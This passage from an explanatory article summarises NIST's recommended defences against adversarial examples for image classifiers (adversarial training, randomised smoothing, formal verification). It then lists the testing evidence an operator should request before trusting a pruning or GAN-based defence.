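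### What NIST recommends, and what to ask for

Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence that have proved resilient:

- Adversarial training.
- Randomised smoothing, which lowers accuracy and typically certifies only some of the test images.
- Formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to prove that a network's answer can't change within a given budget, but doesn't scale well to large networks.

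NIST's taxonomy lists neither feature pruning nor cleaning images with a GAN, though it mentions using a diffusion model to denoise images for randomised smoothing. It also warns that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. NIST's voluntary guidance calls for testing new defences with strong adaptive attacks.

An operator who is considering a pruning or GAN-based defence should ask for at least the following evidence:

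- A description of the attacker that fits the actual system, including what users can see, how many queries they can make and what changes they can make to a picture.
- A white-box attack on the complete system, designed for that defence by people who didn't build it. For a deterministic classifier, AutoAttack is a minimum.
- Transfer attacks from a substitute trained on the defended classifier's own answers, and query attacks that repeat their queries if the defence is random.
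- The same tests on the undefended classifier and on an adversarially trained one.
- Tests with the crops, blurs, stickers or disguises that attackers are likely to use.
- Clean accuracy, delay and consistency of answers, measured on the operator's own pictures and hardware.

If the supplier can't provide this evidence, the operator should assume that the defence adds no security and rely on other measures. Limiting queries and returning labels without scores both make query attacks harder. The operator can also send uncertain pictures to a person. The phishing detector did this with uncertain pages, and Apruzzese and colleagues found their 100 adversarial examples among those pages.
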